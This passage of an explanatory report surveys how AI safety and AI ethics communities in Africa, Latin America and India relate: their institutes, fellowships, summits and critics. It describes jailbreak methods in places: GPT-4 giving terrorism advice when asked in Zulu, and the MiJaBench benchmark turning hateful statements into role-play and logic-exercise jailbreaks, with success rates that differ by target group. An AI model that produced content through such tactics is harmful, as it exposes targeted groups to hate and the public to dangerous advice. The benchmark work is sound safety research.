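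The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security has a broader remit than that definition implies, and it applies the safety camp's methods to many of the ethics camp's problems. It concentrates on harms to marginalised groups, especially women and girls targeted with faked images and disinformation, and it wants communities to report harms themselves. It also plans university courses in technical AI safety, quarterly hackathons, and workshops on red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses.

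IDRC and Britain's foreign ministry pay for the hub. Britain's AI Security Institute funds AI Safety South Africa, so the British government supports both camps in Cape Town.

### Segun and de Vries on safety and ethics

Samuel Segun had already presented many of the paper's ideas on 18 June 2025, in an online seminar held by the University of Cape Town's EthicsLab. The university's event notice, *The Pursuit of AI Safety in Africa* (2025), described a talk covering both preventing harm and technology that serves Africa's development. The fullest record is EthicsLab's *AI Safety in Africa* (2025), written by a participant. The writer doubts that "safety" is an adequate idea and ends by asking whether to move beyond it to "justice or even care", so he or she may have been kinder to the critics than to the speaker.

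Segun began by saying that safety is about whether a system behaves reliably and avoids unintended harm, while ethics is about whether the system and the society that shapes it are just and inclusive. He then discussed malicious use, malfunction and systemic risk, with examples much like those in the later paper. He warned against copying the EU's AI Act without adapting it, because a law that nobody enforces only appears to protect people.

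He finished with five proposals, four of which reappeared in the paper. The one left out was to enforce laws as well as pass them. The published plan has a yearly African Union forum instead, although its section on human rights still includes a call for legal safeguards.

By the end of the talk, "safety" included justice, exploited labour, human rights and environmental damage, much of which Segun had first assigned to ethics. Jantina de Vries, a bioethicist at the university, asked whether ethics loses its critical edge when safety absorbs it. People might treat political problems as technical ones, or assume that preventing harm is the same as achieving justice. De Vries wanted more attention to how people use these systems and to the social conditions that leave some people more exposed than others.

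The police cameras in Uganda show why the question matters. Engineers can measure and reduce how often the cameras mistake one person for another, but cameras that correctly identify government critics at a protest put those critics in more danger. A safety institute staffed by engineers might never ask whether the police should have the cameras at all, which no accuracy test can settle.

Segun could fairly reply that his definition of safety does address this, since he counts the cameras as malicious use however well they work. The International AI Safety Report is similarly broad, covering bias and lost jobs as well as biological weapons. Africans also have a practical reason to claim the term. Governments have built institutes and summits around "AI safety", and Africans who leave the term to others may have little influence over what those bodies study.

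The published paper gives some support to each of them. It discusses software that predicts crime or creditworthiness, and concludes that deploying such systems is "not advisable" even with good local data, because AI predicts social behaviour poorly. Rejecting deployment rather than proposing a technical fix suggests that ethics work can remain critical under the safety label.

Other parts of the plan support de Vries's worry. The paper describes lost jobs and environmental damage at length, but none of its five proposals is devoted to either. The detailed technical proposals deal with fakes and disinformation, which are easier to test for. The early-warning system would scan social media, private messaging and radio, and let the authorities act quickly on what it finds. Yet the paper also warns that African governments use AI to watch their opponents. The plan doesn't explain how anyone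 could build such a system without strengthening surveillance, a question the EthicsLab had raised in its account.

Segun's broad definition is defensible, but he didn't discuss how an institute responsible for everything from electronic waste to human extinction should decide what to test first, and the definition doesn't help with that choice. De Vries's question is most useful here, because staff who think of their work as technical will tend to choose the problems they can measure.

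Research ICT Africa, a long-established policy institute, seems to accept the word "safety" as long as justice is included. Its *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* describes a later webinar about the paper, where the institute's researcher Scott Timcke said that "AI safety without justice is just safety for some." Darlington Akogo, of the Ghanaian company minoHealth AI, spoke at the same event about an AI agent he had prompted to design toxic substances. That is a typical concern of the safety camp, and Timcke agreed that nobody should neglect the area.

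Research ICT Africa uses a different label, "Just AI", for its own work. *RIA Announces 2026 Africa Just AI Conference Fellows* (2026) describes a three-month fellowship in which four researchers who hold or are pursuing doctorates help to develop a framework for "Just AI". The choice of label may depend partly on who is hosting the event.

### Model risks and deployment risks

The most developed African criticism of the safety agenda also comes from Research ICT Africa. *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) distinguishes between model risks and deployment risks. Model risks come from a model's abilities, and include deceiving people, helping to make biological weapons and acting beyond human control. Deployment risks arise when an institution uses the model, and include a welfare system that allows no appeal, or a medical translator that fails in a language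 nobody tested. A model that passes every safety test in London can still do harm in Nairobi because the institutions around it are different.

Liz Orembo, who sits on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy, says the risks from AI models are legitimate and deserve serious attention, but she complains that AI safety institutes measure little else. The institutes depend on companies to give them access to models voluntarily, and their network includes few countries in the Global South, so there is still little evidence about deployment there.

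She also argues that the usual remedies assume a "safe background". Requiring a company to publish its system's failures works where journalists read the disclosures, regulators can act and courts hear complaints. Without those institutions, the company can publish the same document and face no consequences. This is her strongest point, because better tests of the model would not solve the problem.

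The two kinds of risk are less separate than she suggests. *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025) mentions that OpenAI's GPT-4 gave advice on committing terrorism when someone asked in Zulu. The flaw appeared in an African language, but a person anywhere could exploit it. A safety institute concerned only with catastrophe and a group concerned only with Zulu speakers would therefore both have good reason to test models in Zulu.

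Orembo describes some deployment risks as "existential" because they do slow but severe damage to people's lives. Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, went further at a roundtable in February 2026. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026), he said Africa must "redefine what existential risk for Africa on AI means". He dismissed the chance of "an AI pressing a nuclear button in Africa" and said likely threats to democracy and social harmony get less priority than unlikely ones. He accepted that a few scientists should study rogue models but called the subject science fiction.

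This is close to the distraction argument, but the setting was very different from that of the quarrel in English-speaking countries. AI Safety South Africa and ILINA organised the roundtable, and one of the moderators, Michelle Malonza, had co-written ILINA's 2023 paper on catastrophic risk. When her turn came, she didn't challenge Thigo and moved on to ask what Africans want from AI.

She could have objected that a catastrophe that began elsewhere could still kill people in Africa. Jonathan Shock, who directs UCT's AI Initiative, had taken a middle position earlier in the discussion. He called loss of control "extremely important to study" but worried more in the short term about disinformation during elections, much of it aimed at female politicians.

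### Kenya and the case for an African institute

According to Segun and colleagues, Kenya is the only African member of the international network of AI safety institutes and the only member without its own institute. Thigo represented the country at the network's launch in the United States in November 2024. Wiaterek and colleagues still wrote in May 2025 of "Africa's exclusion" from the network's discussions. They may have overlooked Kenya or meant the continent as a whole. Either way, a government with no team to test models has little of its own to contribute to such meetings. Orembo sees encouraging first steps in Kenya's membership and in a scheme in which the communications regulator supervises new uses of AI, but says the country still needs the skills to test foreign systems independently.

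Wiaterek and colleagues combine both camps' concerns in their case for African capacity. They write that models make more false statements in African languages and are easier to trick into harmful answers in those languages, and that future systems could worsen wars, wreck economies or even cause human extinction. Because African leaders have paid more attention to bias than to these other dangers, Wiaterek and colleagues think the severe risks are neglected, whereas Orembo thinks the ordinary ones are. Both can be right, because Orembo is describing foreign institutes and Wiaterek and colleagues are describing African governments.

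They want the Africa AI Council to convene a temporary working group and then a permanent regional task force, because most countries lack the experts to act alone. Smart Africa, an alliance of 40 countries, recently set up the council. The task force could study local risks, check that models meet safety standards and help governments build their own teams. It could draw on existing groups, including ILINA, which Abungu coordinates.

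The council is a questionable host because, as Wiaterek and colleagues acknowledge, it exists mainly to promote an AI industry and will probably avoid heavy regulation. A safety team there might have to criticise systems that the council was encouraging governments to buy. Orembo would instead place a regional institute under the African Union, which has a continental AI strategy and a wider membership, but many more governments would have to agree.

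### Who works with whom

The same few people appear on both sides of the supposed divide:

| Person | Work with AI safety groups | Work on ethics, rights or inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Cecil Abungu | Coordinates ILINA | Co-wrote the African agenda paper; studies algorithmic discrimination |
| Jonathan Shock | University partner of the Cooperative AI fellowship | Helps to lead the African Hub; co-wrote the agenda paper |
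| Sumaya Nur Adan | Co-wrote ILINA's 2023 paper on catastrophic risk | Co-wrote the agenda paper |
| Chinasa Okolo | Wrote with Abungu; spoke at the 2026 roundtable | Spoke at the launch of the African Hub |

Besides signing a joint paper, Abungu has recently researched both catastrophic risk and algorithmic discrimination, according to LawAI's *Cecil Abungu*. Okolo also chaired the discussion in Brookings' *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025), where Grace Chege of ILINA was a panellist. Segun and colleagues cited an article by Chege when they criticised the African Union's AI strategy for including too little on technical safety.

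This cooperation is good evidence that African researchers adopted the labels without the rivalry. It is better evidence than polite websites would be, because people who write a paper together have to agree on a text. They may still have deeper disagreements. With so few specialists and funders, a researcher who started an open dispute could lose collaborators who would be hard to replace. And when a paper has 25 authors, some may sign a broad definition while caring about only one part of it.

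Some of the partners also hope to influence one another. When AI Safety South Africa raised money on Manifund, it listed shaping "the African AI safety research agenda" among the fellowship's aims and hoped the fellows' work would inform the African Hub's research. The fellows studied cooperation between AI agents, while the hub's stated priority is harm to marginalised people. Shock has a role in both, so the research projects chosen at UCT over the next few years should show which agenda has influenced the other more.

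## What did Latin American groups make of the imported AI safety agenda?

Latin American AI safety groups kept the name "AI safety", and most kept the concern about catastrophe, but several widened the term to include bias and other present harms. The fullest overview is a survey of the region that appeared on the EA Forum in June 2026. Egerton Neto, a Brazilian technology policy strategist, almost certainly wrote it. The survey mentions that its writer managed Oxford's Democracy and Technology Program and helped to found the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a research organisation in Switzerland, and Connected by Data's *Egerton Neto* gives the same two facts about him. According to IPIE's *Egerton Neto*, he has worked there on climate misinformation and the protection of children online. Both subjects are closer to digital rights than to AI safety.

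Neto mapped work on catastrophic risk, including loss of control and tests of the most advanced models. He deliberately left out most AI ethics and regulation, so his survey can't show how the two camps compare in size. He acknowledged covering Brazil heavily and Mexico, Central America and the Caribbean thinly. His use of an AI model to help find initiatives may also have favoured groups with good websites.

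He wrote that the mainstream debate in the region is about bias, jobs, surveillance and dependence on foreign technology, and that existential risk is only starting to appear. The governments' shared agenda fits that description. Brookings' *Regional Cooperation Crucial for AI Safety and Governance in Latin America* describes how officials met to discuss AI policy in Santiago in 2023 and agreed on a roadmap in Montevideo in 2024. At a third summit, in the Dominican Republic in June 2026, they took up a new roadmap on AI ethics. *Latin America Unites on Ethical AI Roadmap* lists the roadmap's five pillars: regulation, work, vulnerable groups, the environment and infrastructure. Catastrophic risk isn't one of them, though regulation is a broad heading and could include it.

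Some of Neto's other claims need correcting. He found no university laboratory in the region that does technical alignment research. But the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH) lists a sister project at the University of Buenos Aires, FAIR, that works on alignment, existential risk and AI evaluation. Neto was looking for a laboratory with academic posts and its own computing power. FAIR may have neither, but it belonged on his map. He also dated the collapse of FTX to 2023, when it happened in 2022.

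### Fitting in, building in parallel, reshaping

Neto sorts the region's work into three "postures". In one, people *fit in* by taking jobs at existing institutions in the North and contributing to research from there. Neto names several Latin Americans at British and American institutes, including Renan Araújo, the former Condor Camp recruiter.

Those who *build in parallel* want the region to have its own models, data centres and expertise, because it can't shape technology it doesn't possess. The clearest example is LatamGPT, an open language model that draws on regional texts in Spanish, Portuguese and Indigenous languages. CENIA, a Chilean AI centre, coordinates the project. Neto could find no systematic safety tests of the model.

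He prefers to reshape what arrives from abroad, an approach he explains with the Brazilian idea of *antropofagia*, or cultural cannibalism. In the 1920s, Brazilian modernists argued that artists should devour European culture and turn it into something Brazilian, rather than imitate or refuse it. The poet Oswald de Andrade summed this up as "Tupi or not Tupi", a pun on Hamlet and the name of an Indigenous people whom European chroniclers had described as cannibals. In AI safety, the idea means remaking a foreign method or institution around local problems.

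Fitting in is close to what this reference calls adoption, and reshaping is close to adaptation. Building in parallel is neither, because a country can own a model without having decided which of its dangers matter. Neto's scheme has no category for resistance, because *antropofagia* rules out refusal. It therefore leaves out Latin Americans who have looked at the safety agenda and think it is wrong, though Neto acknowledges that they exist and says their argument isn't stupid.

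Some readers doubted that local work was the best use of people's time. One, who had looked at early careers in AI safety in Chile, replied that people there strongly prefer local projects but can rarely make a good case for those projects' impact. The reader thought most of the best opportunities were in the United States, China, Britain and the European Union. Some people in the region therefore fit in with the imported agenda by deliberate choice, and not only because there are no jobs at home.

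### What the groups say they cover

Besides the Buenos Aires hub and the Mexican and Colombian groups that hosted hackathons, the region has a national group, AI Safety Brazil, and the Latin American Network for AI Safety (LANAIS). AI Safety Brazil appears in *Comunidades & Organizaciones*, a directory of the region's AI safety groups. A Spanish organisation, the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG, "Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks"), also studies the region.

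| Group | What it covers | Closest outcome |
|---|---|---|
| BAISH | "Extinction level risks"; interpretability and model evaluations | Adoption of the label and agenda |
| ORCG | Global catastrophic risks, in Spanish | Adoption of the agenda in another language |
| AI Safety Colombia | Existential risk and "long-term problems", through alignment and governance | Adoption in its description, adaptation in its events |
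| AI Safety México | Technical safety, security, governance and responsible AI | Adaptation |
| AI Safety Brazil | Bias, ethics, alignment and systemic risks | Adaptation |
| LANAIS | AI that is "safe, fair, and transparent" | Adaptation in its definition |

BAISH, which started in 2024, is the Latin American group most like a British or American safety group. In its funding appeal, *Help the Argentinian AI Safety Community Grow*, BAISH says it wants to reduce existential risk by finding talented Argentines, training them and placing them in useful jobs "be it locally or abroad". Its WhatsApp group has more than 250 members, and its monthly events draw 50 to 80 people, about half of them newcomers. *Our Team* lists BAISH's research interests as the written reasoning, evaluation and internal workings of language models, which a laboratory in California could also have listed.

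The hub's supporters also started a scholarship, AI Safety Argentina (AISAR), which offers paid research time with a mentor in the scholars' own city, something the impactRIO students lacked. Scholars work 20 hours a week for six months and, according to BAISH, receive $600 a month plus a computing budget. AISAR had six scholars in the second half of 2025 and has 15 places in the next round.

BAISH says it has helped five members, including its own directors, into full-time AI safety roles, and 20 into outside fellowships and training programmes. All the employers it names are foreign, among them Apart Research and 80,000 Hours, a career adviser with roots in effective altruism. Some of these jobs may be remote, which would let people work for northern institutions without leaving Buenos Aires. The hub now hopes to start a think tank to advise Argentine politicians, which would be its first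 large project with a specifically local purpose.

AI Safety Colombia describes itself in similar terms to BAISH, but its hackathon also brought in people from AI ethics. According to *Running the Bogotá Hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety*, the speakers included two researchers who had built SESGO, a test of bias in Spanish-language AI, and a co-author of Colombia's ethical framework for AI. The organiser also proposed a track on autonomous weapons, in a country where armed groups already attack with modified drones. The event adapted the agenda to Colombia, but the organiser's long-term aim is still to copy BAISH and move talented people reliably into AI safety careers.

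AI Safety México adapted the agenda more deliberately. Before its own hackathon, it looked for related work already under way in Mexico, found mostly security and governance, and started from there. The directory also lists VIGÍA as one of its projects, which searches the government's official gazette for rules affecting AI. VIGÍA's *Government AI Impact Assessment* includes AI agents that pursue the wrong goals as number 14 on its list of risks to look for, but nothing suggests that this concern organises the rest of the list.

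Mexican students similarly adapted a large international survey of AI researchers for people in Yucatán, after reading it in the weekly meetings of a course based partly on BlueDot's material. The resulting pilot, *AI Safety Mexico*, found broad support for government regulation and for a Mexican AI safety agency. A pilot in one state is weak evidence of opinion across Mexico, but it shows that students used an imported course to ask a question about their own government.

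There is less evidence from Brazil. AI Safety Brazil is the country's largest network in the field, according to the directory, and Neto describes its coverage as "full-spectrum", from bias to catastrophe. Neither source shows how much time it spends on each. A separate centre, CEGIA, works on Brazil's main AI bill and on plans for a national AI safety institute, according to Apart Research's *HackTalk*. CEGIA's director of strategy also advises BAISH, which gives the planned Argentine think tank a Brazilian connection.

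LANAIS links many of these people. It is modelled on ENAIS, a European network, and about 60 people joined its online launch, according to BAISH's *LANAIS Launch Event*. Four of its nine board members are from Brazil, two are from Colombia, and one each is from Argentina, Chile and Ecuador. Its definition of safety includes the words "fair" and "transparent", which are close to the name of FAccT, the ethics camp's conference. But its founding announcement is mostly about alignment, "high-impact" careers and connecting local groups, much as a European safety network's would be. LANAIS also says it wants Latin America to speak "with its own voice", but it has not yet named any points of disagreement.

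The AI Futures Fellowship at ITAM, a university in Mexico City, has closed. AISAR is now the closest thing Latin America has to a regular route from student to published researcher.

### MiJaBench and unequal protection

Neto's best example of *antropofagia* is MiJaBench (Minority Jailbreaking Benchmark), a test of language models built at the Federal University of Goiás in Brazil. It checks whether a model that refuses to write hateful text about one group will also refuse when the target is another. Most safety tests can't show this because they count all such attacks under a single heading such as "identity hate", so a model can score well on average while barely protecting one group.

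To build the test in *Safety Is Not Universal*, Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026) took 2,000 hateful statements about each group from existing collections. The statements covered 13 groups in English and nine in Portuguese, with 16 different groups in all. They chose Portuguese source material over translations because insults often depend on culture. A racist reference to watermelon in American English, for instance, is not offensive in Portuguese.

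A language model then turned each statement into a jailbreak, a request worded to get past another model's safeguards. It set the statement in one of 8,400 invented situations and used one of four tactics, such as asking the target model to play a character or presenting the hatred as an exercise in logic. Brito and colleagues discarded 39 faulty prompts and gave the remaining 43,961 to 14 models. Three large models classified each answer as safe or unsafe, and on a sample of 2,112 answers the majority classification matched that of human experts 90.5% of the time.

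The share of attacks that a single model resisted differed by up to 42 percentage points depending only on the group. The table gives the average differences for groups that appear in both languages. A positive number means the models protected the group better than average.

| Group | English, percentage points | Portuguese, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | +12.3 | +4.9 |
| LGBTQIA+ people | +6.5 | +3.1 |
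| Muslims | +4.9 | +2.1 |
| Jews | +1.2 | +4.4 |
| Native peoples | −2.1 | −1.1 |
| Women | −3.4 | +0.5 |
| Disabled people | −8.1 | −4.1 |

Black people are the best protected group and disabled people the least protected in both languages, though the order in between changes. The gap between them is about 20 points in English and nine in Portuguese. Brito and colleagues suggest that safety training reflects the priorities of American public debate and that this effect is weaker in another language. This is plausible, but they didn't examine the training data. The English and Portuguese halves of the test also use different source statements and a different mix of groups, so the smaller gap doesn't prove that the models treat Portuguese speakers more equally.

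Larger models were safer overall but protected groups less evenly. In the Qwen family, the smallest model resisted 2% of attacks and the largest 16%. The largest resisted 31% of attacks on Black people, but only 7% of those on people with mental disabilities and 8% of those on people with physical disabilities. Part of this widening was unavoidable, because a model that resists almost no attacks can't treat groups very differently. But the spread between groups grew faster than the average resistance rate, so this doesn't explain all of it.

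MiJaBench also describes an attempt to repair a small Llama model by training it to prefer refusals over harmful answers. The researchers left out every example about Native Americans, yet the trained model resisted 73% of attacks against that group, up from 32%. This suggests that it learned something more general than a list of protected groups. However, the researchers included no harmless requests, so they can't tell whether the model learned to recognise hatred or just to refuse more often. A model that refused every question about Native Americans would have scored 100%. The 14 models are also small or old by late 2026 standards, so the figures may not hold for newer ones.

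MiJaBench belongs to both AI safety and AI ethics because it uses safety methods to study an ethics question. Jailbreaks and preference training are standard tools of safety research, and a safety researcher would want to know whether a model has learned a general rule against harm or memorised particular cases. An ethics researcher would start with the disabled people whom the model leaves exposed, and would ask who decided which groups came first. The whole test is about fairness, so Neto is too modest in calling it red-teaming "rather than fairness commentary". It puts the fairness complaint in a form that an engineer can act on.

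The project is weaker evidence of what Latin Americans made of the *imported* safety movement. Brazilian public research money supported it, and its makers thank no AI safety group or fellowship. They probably learned the methods from published papers, as other machine-learning researchers do. The Mexican hackathon teams that tested regional slang and dialect are a better example of a safety programme leading to this kind of work, though they had only a weekend to do it.

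### Does "gradual disempowerment" join the two agendas?

Neto also looks for common ground in theory. In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues used the term "gradual disempowerment" to describe how people could lose control of their future without any machine rebelling. Governments and companies listen to people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and customers. As AI takes over more of these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to people. Each step may look sensible, but together they could leave people with little influence over the economy, culture or the state, and no obvious way to regain it.

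From the middle of the twentieth century, Latin American dependency theorists made a related argument about trade. They held that the region stayed poor because of its place in the world economy, exporting raw materials, importing technology and leaving important decisions to companies and governments elsewhere. Neto thinks reliance on foreign AI continues this pattern, and that worries about superintelligence and sovereignty can be "the same worry at different time horizons".

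The two accounts are alike in describing a slow loss of bargaining power that becomes hard to reverse and can happen without a villain or a single disaster. This makes loss of control easier to discuss with someone who finds a machine uprising absurd. The Mexican hackathon produced one project in this area, on protecting the sovereignty of a "middle power", which Apart selected for further work.

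Dependency theory and gradual disempowerment differ over who gains the power that others lose. In dependency theory, other people gain it, mostly in richer countries. In gradual disempowerment, people in rich countries eventually lose influence too. The idea also assumes that humanity has a fair amount of control to lose, which may not persuade a farm worker in Bolivia or a favela resident in Rio whom governments have always largely ignored.

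Dependence and disempowerment also have different remedies. Suppose a government replaces the foreign AI system it rents for its welfare office with one built on LatamGPT, and lets the new system decide most claims. The country becomes less dependent, but its citizens gain no influence over the decisions, and may lose some if the new system replaces more officials. A law requiring a human official to decide each claim would help with disempowerment, even if the office still rented all its software from an American company.

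Latin America develops AI as well as buying it. Soares Seto interviewed Brazilian technology workers for *AI From the South* and found that Brazil is a centre of AI development with close ties to mining and other extractive industries. A Brazilian mining company with its own AI might gain power over local communities even as the country as a whole becomes less dependent, so the term "sovereignty" leaves it unclear whose control is being protected.

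A proposed Brazilian institute would address concerns about dependence and loss of control together more convincingly. The think tank CEBRI and the research institute ITS Rio have argued for a national AI Safety and Opportunities Institute. By Neto's account, it would give technical advice instead of regulating, and would suit a country that uses more advanced AI than it builds. It could test a foreign system before a ministry came to rely on it, which would help with both concerns. So far it has no legal mandate or budget. Neto also found that the region's AI bills follow the EU's AI Act and that none has a provision on loss of control, so the institute would have little law to build on.

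Gradual disempowerment is a useful translation of one safety concern, but the two agendas still differ. There is little sign yet that people outside the safety community have adopted the idea.

### What the digital-rights groups say

Latin American organisations were challenging the power of technology companies and states well before the region had AI safety groups. Several of the best known seem to have said little about existential risk. Derechos Digitales' *Universal Periodic Review*, a submission to the United Nations on Brazil's human rights record, is about internet access, privacy and discrimination. A submission of that kind would not be expected to discuss superintelligence, but no statement by the group on the subject has been found elsewhere either.

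Data Privacy Brasil has built a library of harms that AI systems have caused. Its *Digital Platforms and Markets* reports that nearly 30% of these harms affected people's psychological and social well-being. Such a record can't include a catastrophe that hasn't happened, so choosing this kind of evidence decides much of the agenda in advance. Its *Artificial Intelligence* reports that the group has also followed the growth of face recognition in Brazil and joined the first United Nations dialogue on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026.

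In May 2023 Joana Varon, founder of the Brazilian feminist organisation Coding Rights, signed an open letter criticising news coverage of AI. So did Paola Ricaurte, a professor at Tecnológico de Monterrey in Mexico who leads the Latin American hub of a feminist AI research network. Coding Rights' *Open Letter to News Media and Policy Makers* lists them beside campaigners and scholars from Africa, Asia and the United States. According to *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns*, by the American media-reform group Free Press, the letter responded to profiles of Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who had left Google and begun warning of an existential threat. Free Press complained that Hinton had dismissed the concerns that many of the signatories had raised.

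The letter is the clearest sign that the rivalry reached Latin America. Scholars and activists who already worked internationally brought it there. Varon and Ricaurte were both affiliated with the Berkman Klein Center, an internet research centre at Harvard. Varon has also worked with Timnit Gebru. Just Security's *Beyond AI Safety Narratives* quotes a proposal that they and the scholar Sasha Costanza-Chock support, for small, community-controlled AI models and decent pay for data labellers. DAIR is trying something similar with its federation of African language companies. Varon helped develop the proposal, so she was not simply adopting an American argument.

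Others in the region have criticised the safety agenda's assumptions separately. In *A hombros de ¿delirantes?* ("On the shoulders of the delirious?"), Movia (2023), who worked with a Bolivian internet foundation, questioned the story that AI was bound to be invented and must end in artificial general intelligence. A Brazilian paper on AI governance, hosted by the legal news site Migalhas, criticised the declaration from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul for dealing almost entirely with extreme risks such as loss of control and neglecting present ones. That is a harsh reading of a text whose full title calls for "safe, innovative and inclusive AI", but it is a recognisable form of the distraction argument.

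These critics targeted a famous scientist, a prediction about technology and an international summit. No Latin American digital-rights group is known to have attacked BAISH, LANAIS or another local safety group. The local groups may be too small or too new to attract criticism, and the critics may not have heard of them.

Some people in Rio kept the word "safety" but contested its meaning. FGV, a university that several Condor Camp participants had come from, hosted a one-day event called *AI Safety from the Global Majority*, with workshops on the risks of particular technologies and on remedies suited to local conditions. FGV invited people to "challenge Western-centric assumptions" about the subject. An AI safety student and a digital-rights lawyer could both have attended without changing their views of what the field is for.

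## Do AI safety and responsible AI form separate communities in India?

In India, AI safety and responsible AI groups train different people for different work, but by 2026 they shared much of their vocabulary. The safety groups look for students and engineers who might do technical research, often with organisations abroad. "Responsible AI" is the usual Indian name for work on fairness, transparency and accountability in systems already in use, and the groups doing this work mostly deal with charities, companies and ministries. The two communities came closest around the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, where a network from the responsible AI side described its own work as "AI safety".

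### Preparing researchers for laboratories abroad

Most of India's AI safety groups have ties to effective altruism. Aditya Arpitha Prasad, EA India's "AI Alignment Field Builder", works with the community-building grants programme of the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's central organisations. In June 2025 about fifteen people spent a week at a retreat in the hill town of Ooty, at roughly $35 each for food and lodging. In *Reflections from Ooty retreat 2.0*, aditya and bhishma write that they wanted to start a community to work on gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence that Neto compared with dependency theory in Latin America.

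The more formal programmes came from Impact Academy, which runs AI safety fellowships. It incubated an Indian organisation, Axiom Futures, which ran two programmes in 2024. One was an online course of eight to ten weeks. Axiom Futures' *Announcing open applications for the AI Safety Careers Course India 2024!* (2024) describes weekly reading, a group seminar and, for some participants, an applied project. The course was mainly for Indians, including those living abroad, and was open to lawyers, economists and high school students.

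The other was a two-month research fellowship for advanced students and working professionals. Fellows had a stipend, housing and an office in Bangalore, and worked on a technical project with mentors from AI safety organisations. Axiom Futures also paid for a week in London. One of its research managers, a 2022 graduate of IIT Bombay, was also an engineer at FAR AI, a safety research group. The fellowship was meant to lead to careers like this, but the manager was on the staff, so this career is not evidence of what the fellows went on to do.

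Impact Academy's Global AI Safety Fellowship was more selective and offered placements further away. Its announcement, *Launching applications for the Global AI Safety Fellowship* (2024), advertised three to six months of paid, in-person research at organisations such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley and the British government's AI safety institute. Fellows whose visas were late could start from a shared office. Anyone who referred a successful candidate would get $2,000.

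According to ScholarshipSet's *Call for applications Impact Academy Global AI Safety Fellowship 2025* (2024), applicants could show their ability with a first-author machine-learning paper, a year of software engineering at a leading technology firm, or a top 1% score on a standardised test. They also needed an interest in reducing the risks from advanced AI. None of these criteria covers knowledge of how an Indian hospital or welfare office works, which matters a great deal in responsible AI.

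AI Safety India, a smaller, volunteer-run group, announced a free online course, *Fundamentals of Safe AI*, to begin in June 2025 (AI Safety India, 2025). It covered alignment, models of risk, governance and "ethical considerations", followed by interpretability, robustness and a supervised project. The group planned two further phases, first a research fellowship in India and then help with publishing papers.

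In *Fundamentals of Safe AI*, a funding request on Manifund, Aditya Raj sought money for a course and hoped for more than 100 participants. Raj, the course's director, had founded an effective altruism group at an engineering college in Agartala and taken several BlueDot courses. One of the advisers worked for ML4Good. Raj asked for at least $6,710, nearly all of it for software such as Zoom and Slack, or $34,210 if the staff were to be paid, but the request raised nothing.

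These groups have adopted the AI safety community's label and agenda. There is no sign that they joined its dispute with AI ethics, but there is little evidence about what their members say in private. There is also no good count of how many Indians these programmes have moved into AI safety work.

### Training organisations that already use AI

Digital Futures Lab, a research group founded by Urvashi Aneja, runs a fellowship for whole organisations. Its *RAIL Fellowship* describes four months of lectures, case studies and individual mentoring for charities and start-ups that want to use AI for social purposes. The programme pays particular attention to caste, class, gender, religion and ethnicity. For example, a charity planning a health chatbot might learn to check whether its data leaves out women from some castes.

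Fourteen organisations took part in the first round, and a published handbook draws on their experience. Digital Futures Lab's *RAI Fellowship 2025* says the aim is to develop "equitable and safe" uses of AI. "Safe" was therefore part of the responsible AI vocabulary before the summit, although here it referred to Indian charities' projects. Unlike successful safety fellows, who often leave their jobs, participants in this fellowship return to theirs.

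The Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) at IIT Madras, one of India's leading engineering universities, is much closer to industry and government. A minister inaugurated it in April 2023, and according to IIT Madras (2023), Google gave it $1 million, about 150 times the minimum AI Safety India asked for. Ericsson later joined CeRAI as another top-level corporate member.

CeRAI's head, Balaraman Ravindran, wanted research on how to explain a model's predictions and guarantee its performance in fields such as health care and banking. The centre also planned to develop training materials with the software industry's association and to work with a legal think tank on a framework for public participation. CeRAI's *Roundup* (2024) announced a summer school on responsible AI.

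Roytburg and Miller counted "explainability" as a safety keyword, so their method could class some of this research as AI safety, such as a CeRAI paper on why a model refused someone a loan. But a bank manager explaining a refusal needs a different kind of explanation from a researcher trying to detect deception in a model, even if some of the mathematics is the same.

IT for Change, an Indian organisation, is closer to Critical AI than Digital Futures Lab or CeRAI, neither of which is mainly trying to stop the spread of AI. At the summit, it held a discussion that went beyond harmful uses and "downstream risk-mitigation" to the political, economic and ecological conditions that AI should have to meet (IT for Change, 2026). This challenges responsible AI as much as AI safety, since both focus mostly on reducing risks.

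### Where the two communities met

The responsible AI side had better access to the Indian government. The Press Information Bureau's *IIT Madras and IndiaAI Mission to Host Global Conclave* (2025) announced a meeting that CeRAI and the government's AI programme held in Chennai that December. The meeting was an official event of the summit, and Ravindran chaired the summit's working group on "Safe and Trusted AI".

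CeRAI's *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI* (2025) lists Aneja on a panel with a speaker from Anthropic. An earlier panel was to include the British AI Security Institute, which under its previous name was one of Impact Academy's placement partners, and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies. None of the Indian safety groups is listed. The panels were still provisional, so the list shows whom CeRAI wanted to include, and some of them may not have attended.

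AI Safety Connect, which brings policymakers together to discuss advanced AI, held an event in New Delhi on 18 February 2026. According to Lokmat Times' *AI Safety Connect convenes 250 global leaders in New Delhi* (2026), Yoshua Bengio warned that AI would be able to do most human cognitive tasks within years, not decades. Amitabh Kant, a former senior Indian official, told the same audience that AI was not fit for purpose unless women, farmers and students used it. At a separate briefing, the organisation's co-founder Nicolas Miailhe discussed misinformation and job losses as well as the race to superintelligence (CIOL, 2026).

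The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data's *Global Partnership network 2026 India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists a symposium on participatory AI at another venue that day, 18 February, from nine to five, so a researcher interested in public participation would have had a reason to go there instead. It also lists a session that morning on international "red lines" for AI, run by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that works mostly on the social effects of data and AI. CeSIA had promoted red lines in France, so the subject had spread from one community to the other, even though the timetable kept many of their members apart.

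The most open invitation came from the safety side. Pandey, Agarwal and Aditya's *AI safety mixer (AI Impact Summit, India)* invited people interested in "AI safety ++", defined to include responsible AI and philosophy as well as alignment and security. The event page shows 81 guests, probably a count of sign-ups. The organisers evidently saw no problem in inviting both communities. However, the phrase makes responsible AI a branch of AI safety, which some people in responsible AI might dispute.

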